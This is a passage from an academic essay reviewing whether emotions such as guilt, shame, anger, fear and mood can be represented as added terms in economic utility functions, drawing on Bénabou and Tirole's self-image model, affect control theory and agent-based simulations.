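The social theorist Jon Elster objected to the third premise in "Emotions and Economic Theory" (1998). He accepted that emotions can raise or lower the utility of a person's options, but argued that they also affect how she chooses between them. In one of his examples, guilt deters a person from stealing a library book. If guilt only lowered the utility of stealing, she should be willing to buy a cheap pill that erases guilt, and then steal the book. Elster thought that anyone guilt could deter from the theft would also feel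 too guilty to buy the pill.

This is a good objection to subtracting a fixed amount of utility for guilt, but it is weaker against Bénabou and Tirole's self-image model, in which guilt comes from what an act reveals about a person's character. Buying the pill reveals much the same thing as stealing the book, so someone who wants to think of herself as honest would refuse it, just as people refuse to ask what a friend's secret would sell for. But if the pill also makes her forget the theft and the purchase, visibility, x, is zero, and guilt no longer deters her in the model. She might still refuse because she thinks stealing is wrong, but in the model that belief is part of her intrinsic valuation, v_a.

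Strong feelings can also change how much a known consequence matters to someone. Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein (2005) had men answer questions either in their normal state or while sexually aroused. The aroused men were less likely to say they would use a condom. They were just as likely to agree that a woman can get pregnant if the man withdraws early, so they seem to have understood the risk equally well but cared less about it. Their answers were hypothetical and may not match what they would do.

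Giving an emotion a fixed weight in a utility function also implies that a feeling half as likely to occur should count about half as much. Bénabou and Tirole assume this when they multiply the image reward by the chance of being seen. But Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) found that the amount people would pay to avoid an electric shock hardly depended on how likely the shock was, whereas the amount they would pay to avoid losing $20 depended heavily on how likely the loss was. If people dread shame as they dread a shock, a small chance of being seen may influence them almost as much as a large one.

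Some feelings depend on which option a person turned down, and these may have no consistent value. Rick and Loewenstein illustrate this with regret. Suppose a person can choose among three gambles, and three outcomes are equally likely.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Gamble B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| Gamble C | $30 | $10 | $20 |

If she chooses A over B, she will regret missing out on an extra $10 under outcomes 1 and 2. If she chooses B over A, she will regret missing out on an extra $20 under outcome 3. Loomes and Sugden's theory assumes that one large regret is worse than two small ones, so she prefers A to B. By the same reasoning, she prefers B to C and C to A. A utility function must give each gamble a single number, but no three numbers can produce this ranking. An economist can still write down a term for regret, but its value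 depends on both the gamble she chooses and the one she rejects.

A person can rank all her options consistently under the image reward, because in any one equilibrium each act leads to a single reputation. This holds even though the size of the reward depends on what else people could have done and on what others do.

### Two replies

Defenders of the added term can let the parameters vary with a person's emotional state. Ruth, for example, stopped giving blood when the voucher arrived because her colleagues' opinion turned a net gain of one point into a loss of half a point. If she quarrels with them and cares half as much what they think, their opinion lowers her utility by 0.75 points instead of 1.5, so she gives blood again. The utility function contains the same terms as before, but anger has reduced the weight on her colleagues' opinion.

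This answers Elster's objection in principle, but the economist now needs a theory of what makes people angry and how much anger changes each weight. Without one, the economist could explain any choice after the fact by assuming a change of mood. A planner who wants to do what is best for Ruth would also have to decide whether to use the weights she has when calm or when angry.

The other reply is that a model of choice need not describe experience. The predictions about payment, publicity and norms require only that people act as if they were trading esteem against money, and they could be right even if shame feels nothing like losing money. I think this reply is sound for prediction but not for all of economists' uses of the model. Butera and colleagues, for example, judge whether public recognition makes people better off by how much those people would pay to receive or avoid it. If people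 overestimate how bad shame will feel, this method makes recognition look more harmful than it is.

### Emotions that fit and emotions that don't

Pride, shame and guilt are the easiest emotions to model as rewards, because they usually follow from something a person did, and she can often foresee them and choose differently. But they can be so strong that they are hard to think of as quantities a person weighs. *Normative Feeling* (Anagnou, Polani and Salge, 2025) recounts how the psychologist Stanley Milgram tried to ask a stranger on the subway for his seat. At first he couldn't speak, and the words "seemed lodged in my trachea". When he finally got a seat, he felt an overwhelming need to justify his request, and his head sank between his knees. The image reward explains this need quite well, since an excuse protects a person's reputation. His inability to speak looks more like a block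 than a loss of utility that he weighed, although he did overcome it after a few attempts.

An added term captures anger less well. Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri (2023), in *Social Value Orientation and Integral Emotions in Multi-Agent Systems*, review experiments in which people turn down small sums of money. Straub and Murnighan (1995) found that people refused small offers just as often when they didn't know that another participant had divided the money. In the model of anger that Chang and Smith describe, an angry player gains by hurting the other player, but these people didn't know there was another player to hurt. Pillutla and Murnighan (1996) found that people who had spitefully refused one offer were more likely to act spitefully towards new partners. Their anger may have carried over, or they may just have been more spiteful.

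Fear can depend on how someone describes a danger. Eric Johnson and colleagues (1993) found that people would pay slightly more for flight insurance against death from terrorism than for insurance against death from any cause, although the second policy covers terrorism too. Foreseen consequences can't explain the difference, so the word "terrorism" probably frightened people while they were deciding.

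Fear may also help people choose well. Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1997) had players draw cards from four decks. Two of the decks paid $100 a card instead of $50, but contained a few losses large enough to make them a bad bet. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex avoided these decks after a large loss, as other players did, but went back to them sooner. They often went bankrupt even though they understood the game. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients felt no fear when they considered a risky card. Other researchers dispute this. If it is right, fear is part of how people evaluate their options, as well as an unpleasant feeling they try to avoid.

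Grief usually follows a loss that nobody chose, so there is often no option to which a term for grief could be attached. Grief may affect later choices mainly by changing how much a person values other things. A bereaved person may lose interest in money, company and reputation at once, and representing that would mean changing most of the parameters in the function.

### Predicting emotions from a utility function

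A model can treat the added terms as causes of emotions rather than as emotions themselves. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach to a British television game show in which two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

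In the model, a player cares about money, about not getting more than his opponent, and about not getting less. Because the game is public, he also cares what viewers infer about each concern. He loses utility if they think he is after the money, and gains utility if they think he dislikes taking advantage of people. These two terms closely resemble Bénabou and Tirole's penalty for looking greedy and reward for looking generous. However, Houlihan and colleagues don't cite Bénabou and Tirole, and take the fairness terms from Fehr and Schmidt. A third reputation term, which Bénabou and Tirole don't have, rewards a player for seeming hard to exploit.

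The model first infers from a player's choice how much he probably cares about each thing and what he expected his opponent to do. It then compares his result with what he expected, and with what would have happened if he or his opponent had chosen differently. Finally, it converts these comparisons into predictions for 20 emotions. Houlihan and colleagues fitted this last step to the predictions of 554 people who had read about imaginary games.

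They tested the model against the predictions of another 1,512 people, who also saw a photograph and a short description of each player, such as his job. The table compares the full model with two simpler versions. The first column of figures measures overall agreement with people's predictions, where 1 is perfect. The second shows how well each version predicted the way people adjusted their answers for particular players.

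| | Overall agreement | Correlation for adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| No inference from the player's choice | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Emotions depend only on money | 0.66 | 0.15 |

People expected a player who stole from a cooperative opponent to feel guilty, and one who split and lost everything to feel envy and contempt. For the same pot, they expected a player who split and won half to be about as joyful as one who stole and won twice as much, which a model based only on money can't reproduce.

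The results are also evidence against matching each term with one emotion. In the fitted model, being seen as unwilling to exploit an opponent has a larger weight in joy, relief and gratitude than in pride. The individual weights are hard to interpret because many of the comparisons are correlated, but reputation clearly contributes to more than pride and shame.

All this concerns what observers think players feel. Houlihan and colleagues didn't measure the players' own emotions. Observers could be wrong about what players feel, as the subway passengers were wrong about their own regret. The emotions in the model also come after the result, so they don't influence the choice. If players foresee their guilt and try to avoid it, the utility function would need another term.

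### Emotion as a mismatch with shared meanings

Affect control theory, a sociological theory, starts from what people and actions mean within a culture. Researchers ask people to rate words on three scales: good or bad, powerful or weak, and active or inactive. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (Hoey and MacKinnon, 2019) uses ratings from 1,742 Americans. On scales from −4.3 to 4.3, a doctor scores 2.7 for goodness, 3.0 for power and 0.2 for activity.

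Events can create impressions that conflict with these ratings, and the theory assumes that people act to make the two match again. An emotion is the difference between the impression and the rating. If one doctor talks down to another, the impression of the second doctor's power falls to −0.1, far below what people expect of a doctor. He shows exasperation, and the first doctor can respond by making up with him. When a doctor harasses a patient, people who see it may try to stop him or may no longer think of him as a doctor.

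The difference has three dimensions, so an emotion has a direction as well as a size. Anger and fear can be equally unpleasant but differ in power. This distinction helps with the problem the first premise left open.

BayesAct, a computational version of the theory, adds uncertainty and ordinary planning. Hoey and MacKinnon want to use it to build artificial agents that can cooperate with people. An agent relies more on shared meanings when a situation is hard to predict, and more on calculation when it is easy to predict. Hoey and MacKinnon contrast this approach with economists' practice of adding rewards for fairness or penalties for inequality, and write that it is "not the same as modifying the utility function directly". They also grant that one could view it as a modification of expected utility, which weakens the contrast.

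A repeated prisoner's dilemma makes the difference clearer. Jung, Hoey and colleagues' *Grounding social interactions with affective intelligence in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* uses a version in which each player either takes $1 or gives the other player $2. A BayesAct agent estimates what kind of person it is and what kind of person it faces, works out which behaviour would suit them, and picks the closest available move. If both are "friends", the suitable behaviour is 0.4 from collaborating and 23.9 from abandoning the other player, so the agent gives. For a "scrooge" facing a friend, the distances are 8.5 and 4.2, so it takes.

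The agent's reward includes only the money, so it doesn't weigh the money against a penalty for breaking a norm, as someone with an image reward would. It cooperates because it begins its search with the socially expected move and has only five seconds, which may not be enough to find a more profitable one. With more time, it might find a way to justify taking the dollar. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, extra time makes no difference, so an experiment could compare the two accounts by varying how long people have to think.

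Jung and colleagues had 70 students play 360 games against one another, a BayesAct agent or one of two simpler programs. One program copied the opponent's last move, and the other cooperated three times and then always defected. BayesAct behaved most like the students, but it had started with their ratings of themselves and of the moves. The other two programs were very simple and neither had an image reward, so the experiment can't show whether BayesAct predicts behaviour better than a utility function that has one.

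### Moods that change preferences

In simulations by Collins and colleagues, a strong mood temporarily replaces an agent's preferences rather than just changing their weights. Each of 300 agents is altruistic, cooperative or selfish, and pairs trade coloured chips that they need to reach a goal on a board. Reaching the goal improves an agent's mood, and missing it makes the mood worse. In the best mood, an agent always tries to make the two scores equal. In the worst, it always tries to beat its partner by as much as possible. A mildly good or bad mood has the same effect half the time, and otherwise the agent follows its usual preferences.

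The table shows average scores in a society with equal numbers of each type.

| | Fixed preferences | Preferences that change with mood |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic agents | 9.3 | 14.0 |
| Cooperative agents | 16.5 | 15.7 |
| Selfish agents | 21.8 | 17.2 |
| Everyone | 15.9 | 15.7 |

Moods greatly reduced inequality and hardly changed the overall average, although the average fell slightly in two of the other three societies. This result is almost built into the model, because successful agents become fairer and unsuccessful ones give less away. The paper's printed formulas for making offers also do the opposite of what its text describes. Collins and colleagues say their simplifications rule out any direct comparison with human emotion.

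Their agents' responses to mood are fixed in advance. Anagnou and colleagues instead let these responses evolve. In their simulation, 100 agents eat from a shared resource that replenishes itself. Agents that run out of energy die, and those with plenty reproduce. Hunger, recent gains in energy and the sight of others being punished can all affect an agent's mood, and mood can affect how much it eats. The direction and strength of these effects start out random and evolve over 2,000 rounds.

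Agents that could only compete for food evolved to eat more when they were doing badly. Their populations grew while food was plentiful, then collapsed. When agents could also punish those who ate too much, they evolved to eat less when losing energy, since the loss was often a sign of punishment. Anagnou and colleagues checked this by artificially improving every agent's mood. On average the agents then ate more, though not in every population.

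A bad mood therefore had opposite effects depending on the society it evolved in. Mood also only adjusts what the agents do. It isn't a reward, because they don't try to feel good. This role is closer to Elster's view than to an added term in a utility function.

Anagnou and colleagues suggest that agents with such moods could eventually restrain one another with signals of disapproval instead of costly punishment, but they haven't simulated this. At the level of punishment they used in their main experiment, only 187 of 1,000 populations survived, compared with 782 when each punishment did a sixth as much damage.

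Neither Collins and colleagues nor Anagnou and colleagues cite Bénabou and Tirole, and neither simulation includes an image reward. The agents in *Normative Feeling* punish one another for what they eat but infer nothing about each other's character. This simulation may help explain why disapproval feels bad, but not why people care whether a good deed looks generous or greedy.
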